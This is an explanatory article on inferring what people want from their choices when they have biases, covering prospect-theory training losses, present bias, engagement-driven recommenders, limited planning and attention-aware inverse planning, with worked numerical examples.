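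Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve, λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, whichever applies, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, explains that the reference point z₀ is the average divergence between the two models over the prompts in the dataset. With β and both λs at 1 and z₀ at 0, doubling the probability of a desirable output raises its value from 1/2 to 2/3, and doubling it again raises the value only to 4/5.

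The method therefore treats a rater's satisfaction as a function of how much more likely the model has become to produce an output, a number raters never see. The function's curve comes from choices about money, and the weights that stand for loss aversion need not come from people. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use a related loss to train control policies on clips labelled safe or unsafe, and set the weights from the balance of the data. If 900 safe clips and 100 unsafe ones are given the same total weight, each unsafe clip gets nine times the weight of a safe one. If the counts are reversed, each safe clip gets nine times the weight of an unsafe one.

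In its experiments, *KTO* did as well as or better than methods trained on comparisons. Its conclusion suggests that loss functions of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases. That may be true, but better performance doesn't establish it. A curve that flattens at both ends also limits the influence of examples far from the reference point. Some of those examples will be mislabelled, so limiting their influence would help whether or not raters value outcomes according to such a curve.

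KTO left out probability weighting. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds it and uses it to explain why training works better online, on outputs freshly sampled from the model, than offline, on a fixed collection. Liu and colleagues argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs, and that training should draw on outputs as often as people perceive them to occur. Online samples come closer to these perceived frequencies than offline ones do. Many training methods also *clip* their updates, limiting the effect of any output whose probability has changed a lot. Liu and colleagues prove that this clipping is a special case of sampling with the human distortion of probability.

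Their own version changes existing losses in two ways. It regularly replaces the frozen copy with a recent version of the model, and it clips the probability ratio of each token (a word or part of one) before computing the loss, in most tests to between 0.22 and 4.48. In tests of instruction-following with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the two changes, training on offline data closed that gap. For one of the losses, it was also more than six times faster than online training.

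None of this measured how people perceive a model's outputs. In the instruction-following tests, a reward model scored the training data and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Liu and colleagues assume the distortion has the same shape as it does for money, because measuring it over so many possible outputs is intractable. They list this assumption as a limitation.

Their results could also be explained by something other than perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy. The changes also worked in mathematics, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on how people perceive it. There, the model kept its accuracy with new outputs sampled 64 times less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter in mathematics because the reasoning is written in human language.

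Both methods imitate the supposed bias. To correct it, developers would have to estimate how raters turn values into labels, use that estimate to infer the values, and train on those. Suppose an answer has a strength worth 5 to a rater and a flaw worth −3. With λ = 2.25, the rater scores the answer at 5 − 6.75 = −1.75 and marks it undesirable. A developer who knew λ could tell that the label is compatible with a net benefit of 2. KTO uses the label uncorrected and makes the answer less likely. If the developer also gives undesirable labels extra weight to represent loss aversion, the same bias counts twice, once in the label and once in the loss. Whether to correct the bias depends on the rater and the task. Someone checking medical advice might well endorse the extra weight on a flaw, while someone rating jokes might not.

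## Present bias and plans that change

People weigh outcomes by how soon they come as well as by their size and probability, and many give extra weight to immediate outcomes. This *present bias* leads people to make plans and then drop them, so an observer can infer opposite preferences from the same person's choices at two different times.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The discount factor γ in the Bellman equation can't produce such changes of mind. One more day of waiting always multiplies a reward by γ, so somebody who takes 100 now over 110 tomorrow would also take 100 in 30 days over 110 in 31. *Hyperbolic discounting* instead multiplies a reward that is d days away by

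1 / (1 + kd)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, 110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes 100 now. But 110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, while 100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so a month ahead the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day the comparison is 100 against 55 again, and they take the 100.

Economists often use a simpler version called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies everything in the future by an extra factor, b (economists write β). At b = 0.8, any later outcome, good or bad, loses an extra fifth of its weight, whether it is a day or a year away. At b = 1, there is no present bias.

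### Naive and sophisticated planners

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, 30 for the benefits one step after that, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to somebody deciding whether to join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

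A *naive* person doesn't foresee this, so they join, go home and lose 1. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins.

Both the naive and the sophisticated person overweight the present, but the naive person also has a false belief about their own future choices, which gym attendance records could correct. The sophisticated person already knows what those records would show, so a trainer who charges for missed sessions might help them more.

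*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that sophisticated people, who lack the naive person's false belief, procrastinate less over unpleasant jobs but take pleasures too early. Suppose a bottle of wine would be worth 6 this year, 10 next year and 16 the year after, and its owner has a b of 0.5 and no other discounting. A naive owner compares 6 now with 0.5 × 16 = 8 and waits, but opens the bottle next year because 10 is more than 8. A sophisticated owner knows that they would open it next year, so they compare 6 with 0.5 × 10 = 5 and open it now.

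### Measuring the bias and the false belief

Money is an easy way to illustrate present bias but a poor way to test for it, because people can save a payment for later, whereas they feel effort as they work. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little time inconsistency when people chose between payments on different dates, and considerably more when they chose when to do tedious work.

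*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured both present bias and people's awareness of it. Over three days, online participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both that day and on later days. They also predicted what they would choose on those later days. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, but expected a gap of 10%. Estimates of b for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, while participants' predictions implied values between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, b was close to 1 on average.

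People therefore seem to be partly naive, but estimates of how naive vary widely. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. It estimated a b of 0.83 and concluded that people understood only 9–18% of their own present bias. The midpoints of Cerrone and colleagues' ranges give about 60%. Perhaps people find it easier to predict their own choices a day or two ahead.

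Some procrastination may come from misjudging future free time rather than from discounting. The student with the late paper could put off writing because they expect more free time next week than they will have. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) describes an experiment that separated the two causes. Participants divided tasks between two days and could revise the division on the first evening, unless they had committed to it that morning. A week later, some of them saw how much work they had put off. Seeing this should lead people who had misjudged their free time to put off less. People with present bias should put off just as much, but might become more willing to pay for a binding commitment.

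Breig and colleagues classified the people who had moved work in the first week and then saw their records. They attributed the behaviour to false beliefs in 39% of cases, to discounting in 25% and to both in 21%. The remaining 15% fitted neither explanation. These shares are rough because the researchers classified each person by comparing them with a similar participant who saw no record.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

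An observer who doesn't know which of these explanations is right can consider them all at once. Evans and colleagues do this with Bayesian IRL, describing a person by five unknowns:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is the person's beliefs about the world, U is their utilities, and Y is their type, which can be naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. The discount rate is k, and α is a noise parameter that works like the rationality parameter β.

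The two time-inconsistent types differ only in how they predict their later choices. A naive person assumes they will still count delays from today, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts that they will count delays from the time of each choice.

In the example, somebody walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. There is a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop, and the direct route to the cafe passes the farther branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, while a cafe meal is worth 3 on arrival and 8 one step later. With k = 1, the options look like this:

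| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the farther donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 0.81 | |
| Farther donut shop | 6 | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| Cafe, direct route | 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |
| Cafe, longer route | 10 | 0.94 | |

Alice, who is naive, takes the direct route to the cafe and ends up eating a donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that the direct route would end in a donut worth 0.68, so she takes the longer route.

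Someone who had wanted a donut all along would have gone to the nearer branch, so the model infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, but not by enough for her to resist the donut.

If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

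Evans and colleagues also gave their model three trips by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and took the detour to the cafe on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. Their model, which allows for it, gave a probability of only 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. The probability rose when they made very noisy choices less likely in the prior.

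They then compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation (for Alice) or avoiding it (for Beth). In the second, 71 participants saw one route without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. These participants mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also favoured these explanations, because temptation fits the routes only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

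Fifty people judged the three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. These experiments suggest that the model reasons somewhat as people do. They can't show that either is right, because Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check.

### Limits on recovering the reward

Even unlimited observation of a person's choices may not be enough to determine their reward function. Skalse and Abate assume that an observer knows how the person discounts, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and exactly how often they choose each action in every state. Boltzmann choices depend only on the gaps between Q-values. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour therefore determines the reward function only up to changes that shift every Q-value in a state by the same amount, which they call *potential shaping*.

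With exponential discounting, this ambiguity is harmless when an assistant plans in the same setting with the same discount factor, because the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions. With other kinds of discounting, the best actions for a patient person can differ between these reward functions.

For example, two naive gym members can have the same Q-values even if only one benefits from exercising. The first has the rewards given earlier, so joining has a Q-value of 1 and exercising has a Q-value of −1, while going home is always worth 0. The second gains 1 from joining, loses 1 by exercising and gets no later benefit. These rewards also give Q-values of 1 and −1, so the two members behave identically at every β. Without discounting, though, the first would gain 13 from joining and exercising, while the second does best to join and go home. An assistant that urged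 both to exercise would help only the first. An assistant could tell them apart by offering a membership that forces them to exercise, because only the second would expect to be worse off.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function in nearly every environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the person discounts the first step exactly as the assistant would. A good prior may still favour one explanation, but the choice then rests on the prior, because the person's behaviour is consistent with both.

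An observer also has to estimate the discounting. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions under which choices determine b exactly, but it assumes that the person is fully sophisticated, and the effort experiments suggest that few people are.

### Two systems

Other models explain changes of plan by a conflict between an impulsive *system 1* and a deliberate *system 2*. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives each system its own reward function. The person maximises the system 2 reward minus a self-control penalty, which is ψ times the system 1 reward they give up. For example, suppose a donut scores 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, and a kale smoothie scores 0 and 1. The smoothie is then worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person chooses the smoothie if ψ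 is below 2.

Both systems discount a snack eaten tomorrow, but system 1 discounts it more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold for choosing the donut rises from ψ = 2 to ψ = 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Somebody with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today but orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

In Peysakhovich's simulations, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred that the people liked donuts, because those who started near a donut ate it. Two-system models with the right assumptions inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. A two-system model with the wrong assumption about how system 1 anticipates later choices made the same mistake as ordinary IRL.

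### Clicks and considered wishes

Online platforms make the same inference on a large scale when they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it, even though the guest may have wanted someone to move the bowl away.

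In their model, each item is worth v to a user's system 2 while the user is still interested, and W is what the user could gain elsewhere in the same time. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q. With probability p, system 1 carries them on to the next item whether they are interested or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

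expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the second term covers the time after the user has lost interest.

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. At p = 0, a session lasts 5 items on average and benefits the user by 5. At p = 0.8, it lasts 9 items and the benefit falls to 1. If the company keeps increasing p, sessions lengthen to 10 items at about p = 0.83, above which the benefit would be negative and the user stops visiting. Raising q to 0.9 with p at 0 also produces sessions of 10 items, but with a benefit of 10. The company can't tell from session length alone which change it has made.

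This does not require bad intent, since the platform in the model is trying to make users happy. Courts have also considered intent, and Brookings (2026) reports that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

Tests on real platforms suggest that the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want depends on the content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like those in their feeds. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the newest tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. In a study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed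 Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds based on stated preferences differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did.

Longer experiments fit the prediction that engagement can rise before users leave. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a Facebook test that removed some quality filters for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

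Return visits might be a better guide than clicks to what users value. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses them for this purpose. But people also return out of habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults that letting people limit their future screen time substantially reduced it. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

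Ratings can also help a system distinguish an item's lasting value from its immediate pull. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) calls these *enrichment* and *temptation*, and models both choices and ratings as weighted averages of the two. It assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, a documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.8 as a choice and 6.8 as a rating. A celebrity clip with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9 scores 7.2 as a choice and 4.2 as a rating. If the weights are known, a system can calculate an item's enrichment and temptation from its two scores.

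Recommending only the most enriching items would still be a mistake, because users may not watch them. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Their recommender therefore weighs how enriching an item is against how likely the user is to choose it. In simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens, it did better than recommenders that treated choices as true preferences or considered only enrichment.

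### Which self counts

An assistant that infers conflicting preferences must still choose which ones to serve. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Peysakhovich sees this as an advantage of two-system models, because anyone who accepts that assumption can judge whether an intervention helps. A hyperbolic model doesn't specify which day's preferences to use.

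Counting the days on which a person holds each preference doesn't settle which one to favor, because the result depends on when the offer is first made. In the example with 100 and 110, the person prefers to wait while the smaller payment is more than nine days away, is indifferent at nine days, and prefers the smaller payment after that. Over the whole month, the person prefers to wait on 21 days and prefers the smaller payment on 9. If the offer had first been made a week before the smaller payment, the person would have preferred the smaller payment every day.

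Present bias can't distort a plan made in advance, because everything in the plan is still in the future. But the planner also isn't feeling the effort or pain involved. The woman who planned to give birth without an anaesthetic, for example, wasn't yet in labour. Plans can also depend on when people make them. Breig and colleagues note that, in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, people who had just finished their tasks volunteered for less future work than people who were about to start.

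Following users' considered wishes may also have effects that others would object to. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets users said they wanted, the feeds were less angry and partisan. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The young adults in the 2026 study said they wanted politically diverse views, so feeds based on what users say they want won't necessarily remove the other side's posts.

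An assistant can sometimes let the person decide, for example by offering a screen-time limit. Setting one shows which preference the person wants to prevail. Someone who doesn't set one may be content with their habits, or naive and see no need for it, so it makes sense to show people their past use before offering the limit. It also matters how hard the limit is to remove, because a strict one binds even a person who later has a good reason to change the plan.

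## Limited planning and attention

People also abandon plans because they didn't look far enough ahead when making them, or because they overlooked something. A chess player who loses the queen in four moves may know the rules and want to win, but have stopped calculating after three. A modeller whose model omits this kind of planning error will attribute it to the player's beliefs or values.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

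An *h-step planner* works out the consequences of the next h actions and ignores everything after them. Chan and colleagues model this by applying the Bellman equation a fixed number of times instead of repeating it until the values settle:

V₀(s) = 0

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vᵢ(s′) ]

The person acts on the values after h rounds. At h = 1 only the immediate reward counts.

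Heavy discounting also makes people short-sighted, but in a different way. Suppose a path to the left gives a reward of 1 after two steps and a path to the right gives a reward of 10 after six. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward has a sixteenth of the weight of the earlier one, so the 10 counts as 0.625 and the person goes left. A planner with h = 4 also goes left, because the reward of 10 is beyond its horizon. Raising the 10 to 20 makes the discounter go right, but the four-step planner would go left however large that reward was. The four-step planner doesn't discount rewards within its horizon, so it prefers 1.1 in four steps to 1 in one step, while the discounter prefers the 1.

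The two also need different help. Mentioning the 10 may be enough to send the four-step planner to the right, but the discounter already knew about it. (Chan and colleagues also found that a short horizon can make a driver's rewards easier to infer, if the observer knows about it.)

A short planning horizon can make people change their plans even without present bias, because they consider costs and rewards only as they get close to them. The economists Gabaix and Laibson get a similar result with a model in which people forecast the future imprecisely and therefore act as if they discounted it. These people seem more patient when they have experience of the decision or more time to think, and less patient when they are distracted. Unlike the sophisticated gym member, they don't want to bind themselves in advance, because they don't have a self-control problem.

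### Resource rationality

The resource-rational account of anchoring applies a more general theory. According to *resource rationality*, people use the way of thinking that gives the best return after subtracting its cost, which often means the cheapest one that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of thinking, m*, roughly as

m* = the m that maximises E[u(result) | m] − E[cost of thinking | m]

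Here m ranges over the methods a human brain can carry out, u is how good the resulting decision is for the person, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already and left people with simple rules that work well on average, so nobody has to solve it in their head.

Infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behaviour, and psychologists have proposed so many rules of thumb that it is often hard to predict which one somebody will use in a new situation. The argument for assuming that people use their limited mental resources well is that a researcher can then derive the rule from the task and the resources each rule requires. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends the approach to engineers for this reason, and adds that they can derive the rule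 with the same mathematics they use for planning. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals in AI safety have adopted the idea because people's thinking is limited and their preferences may be inconsistent.

One objection to explaining choices by the effort of thinking is that almost any choice fits some assumed level of effort. Suppose that reading one review of a phone improves a shopper's choice by $10 on average, a second review by another $5, a third by $2.50, and so on. If a shopper reads two reviews, the effort of reading each one must be worth between $2.50 and $5 to them. If they had read none, or seven, a different level of effort would have explained that just as well. In a commentary printed with the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume one kind of limit for memory, another for attention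 and another for language, and warn of "just-so" theorizing.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either base an assumed limit on evidence or test it. The shopper example shows how a test could work. If twice as much is at stake, the reviews are worth $20, $10, $5 and $2.50, so the theory predicts that the shopper will now read exactly three if reading each one costs between $2.50 and $5. The theory's predictions can also prove wrong when the experimenter controls how much slower answers reduce the reward. In some experiments, people judge which way most of a cloud of dots is moving, and earn points at a rate that depends on their speed. They deliberate for longer than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would require. Still, Lieder and Griffiths accept that identifying people's real limits is a bottleneck, and they offer the theory as a method for generating hypotheses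 rather than as a claim that people are rational.

It is harder to infer people's preferences from their choices without knowing how much effort thinking takes them. A shopper who stops after reading two phone reviews might find reading tiresome, or might not much care which phone they get.

### Planning in a simplified picture

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the picture they plan with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a picture a *construal* and give it the value

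value of a construal = how well its plan works in the real situation − number of things it includes

For example, somebody rearranging a living room might think about the coffee table but not the couch. The plan for moving the table seems fine until the person backs into the couch.

In their first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles, all in plain view, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that a good construal would include. A later experiment tested 78 people's memory of where obstacles had been, and put some important obstacles far from the best route to separate usefulness from closeness. The formula again predicted their answers, and dropping it from a statistical model hurt the fit more than dropping any of ten alternatives. The formula's cost term was a simple count of obstacles,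 so the researchers had less room to adjust it to the results. But memory is an indirect measure of what people used to plan. Ho and colleagues also leave open how anyone finds a good construal, given that working out its value requires the full picture.

Mathematically, a construal is a simplified transition model, so omitting an obstacle looks the same as falsely believing that the way is clear. But a person who has left out an obstacle can point to it when asked, and may well include it when planning for a new goal if it blocks the way. A false belief would persist when the goal changed.

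### How an overlooked patch of ice looks like indifference

Suppose a driver's lane crosses a patch of ice between two traffic cones. A car on the ice has a 40% chance of sliding into a cone. The penalty is 10 for hitting a cone and 2 for steering around the ice. Going straight has an average penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the driver should steer around the ice. But the driver overlooks the ice and goes straight.

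An observer who assumes that the driver took everything into account, and who doesn't know the cost k of hitting a cone, will conclude that

0.4k < 2, so k < 5.

If the driver also crosses a similar patch that they could have avoided at a cost of 0.2, the observer concludes that k is below 0.5 and that this driver hardly minds hitting cones. An assistant that took over driving with this estimate would hit a cone to avoid a swerve costing 1, when the driver actually needed a warning about the ice.

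An observer who already knows that k is 10 has to find another explanation, such as that the driver likes ice and values it at more than 2. The driver's behaviour on other roads would show that both explanations are wrong. This driver would swerve round a cone in a dry lane, which somebody indifferent to cones wouldn't do, and would never go out of their way to reach ice.

### Attention-aware inverse planning

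In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reverse this reasoning by taking the driver's rewards as known and inferring what the driver tends to overlook. The observer knows the whole scene and records the driver's position and action at each moment, but not where the driver is looking.

Their model starts from the value of a construal, as Ho and colleagues define it, and adds a habit of attention. A driver with years of icy winters behind them may look out for ice even when it hardly matters, and one from southern California may ignore it. The probability that the driver plans with a set C of objects is

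P(C) ∝ exp( value of C + λ × number of ice patches in C )

with a similar term for each other type of object. A negative λ is a bias towards ignoring ice.

Once the driver in the example has noticed the cones, also noticing the ice saves 4 − 2 = 2 and takes 1 in effort, for a net gain of 1. With no bias, the driver notices the ice 73% of the time. A bias of λ = −10 lowers the total to −9, and the driver almost never notices it. If the cones are replaced with parked cars, a crash loses 100 plus the 100 for reaching the destination. Noticing the ice then saves 78, so even a driver with λ = −10 notices it, and only a much stronger bias, such as λ = −100, makes them drive over it.

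To infer λ from a recorded drive, the method considers every possible construal and calculates how probable the driver's actions would be if the driver had planned with only those objects:

P(drive | λ) = Σ_C P(C | λ) × Πₜ P(actionₜ | situationₜ, C)

The product covers all the actions in the drive, and the sum weights each construal by how likely a driver with that λ is to form it. The estimate is the λ that makes the recorded drives most probable.

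Banerjee and colleagues first tested this method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world, with 125 drives each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars much less accurately. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers with quite different habits all attend to it and behave alike. The method may therefore be least accurate at measuring biases about the most dangerous objects.

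Banerjee and colleagues applied an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method to 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. The method could attribute the driver's behavior to a liking for ice between cones, to noise or to discounting. The original driver had crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the driver model fitted by the method crossed the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the destination. The method's explanation was therefore wrong and also predicted behavior badly, although Banerjee and colleagues had chosen this scene to show that this could happen.

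#### The Waymo scenes

For a more realistic test, the researchers chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which a car had to merge, give way or change lanes. An AI driver trained in a simulator controlled that car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. To simulate inattention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the AI driver. In one highway scene, it drove almost normally when it could see only the car it had to overtake, but when it could see only a car behind it, it headed straight for its destination and crashed.

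Three biases determined which vehicle a simulated driver noticed: the vehicle's angle from straight ahead, its direction of travel relative to the driver's, and whether it was getting closer. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different strengths of these biases, and reliably recovered each driver's bias strengths from 80 nine-second drives. More data stopped helping at about that amount, or 12 minutes of driving per driver.

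These tests used only simulated drivers. The same model generated and interpreted their behaviour, so the results show that the calculation works, but not whether people's attention follows the formula. Each simulated driver also kept one construal for the whole drive, whereas a real driver would presumably notice if a car suddenly braked.

For learning what people want, the most serious limit is the assumption that their reward is already known, because it removes the problem of telling whether someone overlooked an option or didn't care about it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) treats both a person's understanding and their rewards as unknown. In its example, someone walks through a maze without understanding its notches, so the goal they reach most often isn't the one they prefer. A method that inferred only rewards could be misled by this, while one that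 inferred the walker's understanding and rewards jointly identified the preferred goal. The demonstration was small, and the paper leaves larger sets of possible construals and rewards to future work.

### Inferring how long somebody thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how much planning a person does before acting. In its opening example, a person in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is the same length but harder to find, they go to the blue one. A Boltzmann-rational person would be equally likely to choose the orange star both times, because the values haven't changed. A person with limited search might still want the orange star but need a hint to turn right.

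The model treats the *budget* n, the number of steps for which the person's search runs, as a hidden quantity:

P(a | s) = Σₙ P(n | person) × P(a | s, rewards, n)

One 20-step search is enough to try every budget from 1 to 20 steps, because it produces the answers for the smaller budgets along the way.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated maze-walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It inferred how far each one planned almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its rationality parameter was similar for all five walkers. Jacob and colleagues think their method's remaining errors came from wrong estimates of the rewards, which would mean it can misjudge what somebody wants even when it correctly infers how far they plan.

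The budget model's advantage nearly vanished with real people. In human chess games, it predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a rival that adjusted a different part of the same search. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, it did slightly better than a Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill (84.0% against 83.9%) and worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. The chess budgets seem to measure how much players think, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. But chess players all want to win, so researchers couldn't use these games to test whether the method can distinguish a player's budget from what the player wants.

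### Designing situations that reveal planning

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (July 2026), Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues search for situations that reveal how far ahead a person looks, since some situations reveal nothing about it. Their planners face a branching tree with a hidden reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4 at each point. They can pay 1 to uncover a reward, as often as they like, before choosing a path from the root to the end of a branch. The planners differ in their horizon (one, two or three steps) and, in some tests, in whether they remember the last two or the last five rewards they uncovered.

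The researchers score each tree by its *expected information gain*:

gain = uncertainty about the planner beforehand − average uncertainty after watching

Entropy measures the uncertainty and is zero when only one explanation remains. The table shows results for trees with two branches at each point, when only the horizon was unknown.

| Depth of tree | Expected information gain | Correct horizon, small test | Correct horizon, larger simulation |
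|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.258 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.394 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.495 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.522 | 67% | 72% |

With three possible horizons, chance accuracy is 33%, so the shallowest tree did no better than chance. The perfect score at depth 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because every figure in that column is a multiple of a third, which suggests one set of observations per horizon. In the larger simulation, depth 5 did slightly worse than depth 6.

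Dubey and colleagues conclude that no tree is best for every purpose. When memory was also unknown, the depth-5 tree gave the most information about five of the six types of planner, but shallower trees gave more information per click, which matters if participants get tired. The researchers also trained a neural network to rank the trees without repeating the full calculation. In that test, the network and the rule "use the largest tree" both ranked the trees perfectly. The researchers expect the network to be more useful where no such simple rule exists.

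These planners were also simulated, and each had a fixed horizon. The chess budgets rose with the time allowed, which suggests that people's horizons may not be fixed. Someone who looks five steps ahead in an unhurried game of clicking on trees may look only one step ahead when driving through a busy junction, so an assistant would need to measure the horizon in conditions close to those where it will be used.

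## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from preference

The methods for measuring attention and planning horizons work only if the observer already knows something else about the person, usually what they want. Suppose a risk-neutral homeowner will pay at most $900 a year for insurance that fully compensates them for a flood. They may believe the chance of a flood is 1% and value what they would lose at $90,000, or believe the chance is 3% and value it at $30,000. The expected loss is $900 in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the purchase alone which is true.

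If the true chance is 1%, good advice is to pay up to $900 in the first case and up to $300 in the second. An adviser can't tell which case this is from the purchase, or even from ten years of renewals at the same price.

### Probability times utility

A side bet can reveal how likely a homeowner thinks a flood is only if money is worth as much to them after a flood as in a dry year. If it is, a homeowner who thinks the chance of a flood is 1% should pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a flood, and one who thinks it is 3% should pay up to $3. But $100 might be worth three times as much to someone who has just spent their savings on flood repairs. A homeowner who anticipates this would pay about $3 for the ticket even if they think the chance is 1%.

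Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the circumstances in which it arrives. The expected utility of an option a is

U(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states, here a flood or a dry year. Probability and utility appear only as a product, so anyone can replace p(s) with different probabilities q(s), replace u(a, s) with u(a, s) × p(s)/q(s), and get the same total for every option. For example, take a homeowner who believes 3%, gives everything that happens in a flood a third of the weight, and gives everything in a dry year 2% more. Across all possible bets and insurance contracts on the flood, this person chooses exactly as the 1% believer does.

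*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes adding hypothetical choices to solve this. Suppose we ask the two original homeowners what they would pay if they knew the chance was 2%. The first answers $1,800 and the second $600. These answers give each homeowner's loss, and the $900 each actually pays then gives the chance each believes in. The method requires people's actual preferences to be consistent with their hypothetical ones. A homeowner who can't imagine odds they don't believe would give misleading answers.

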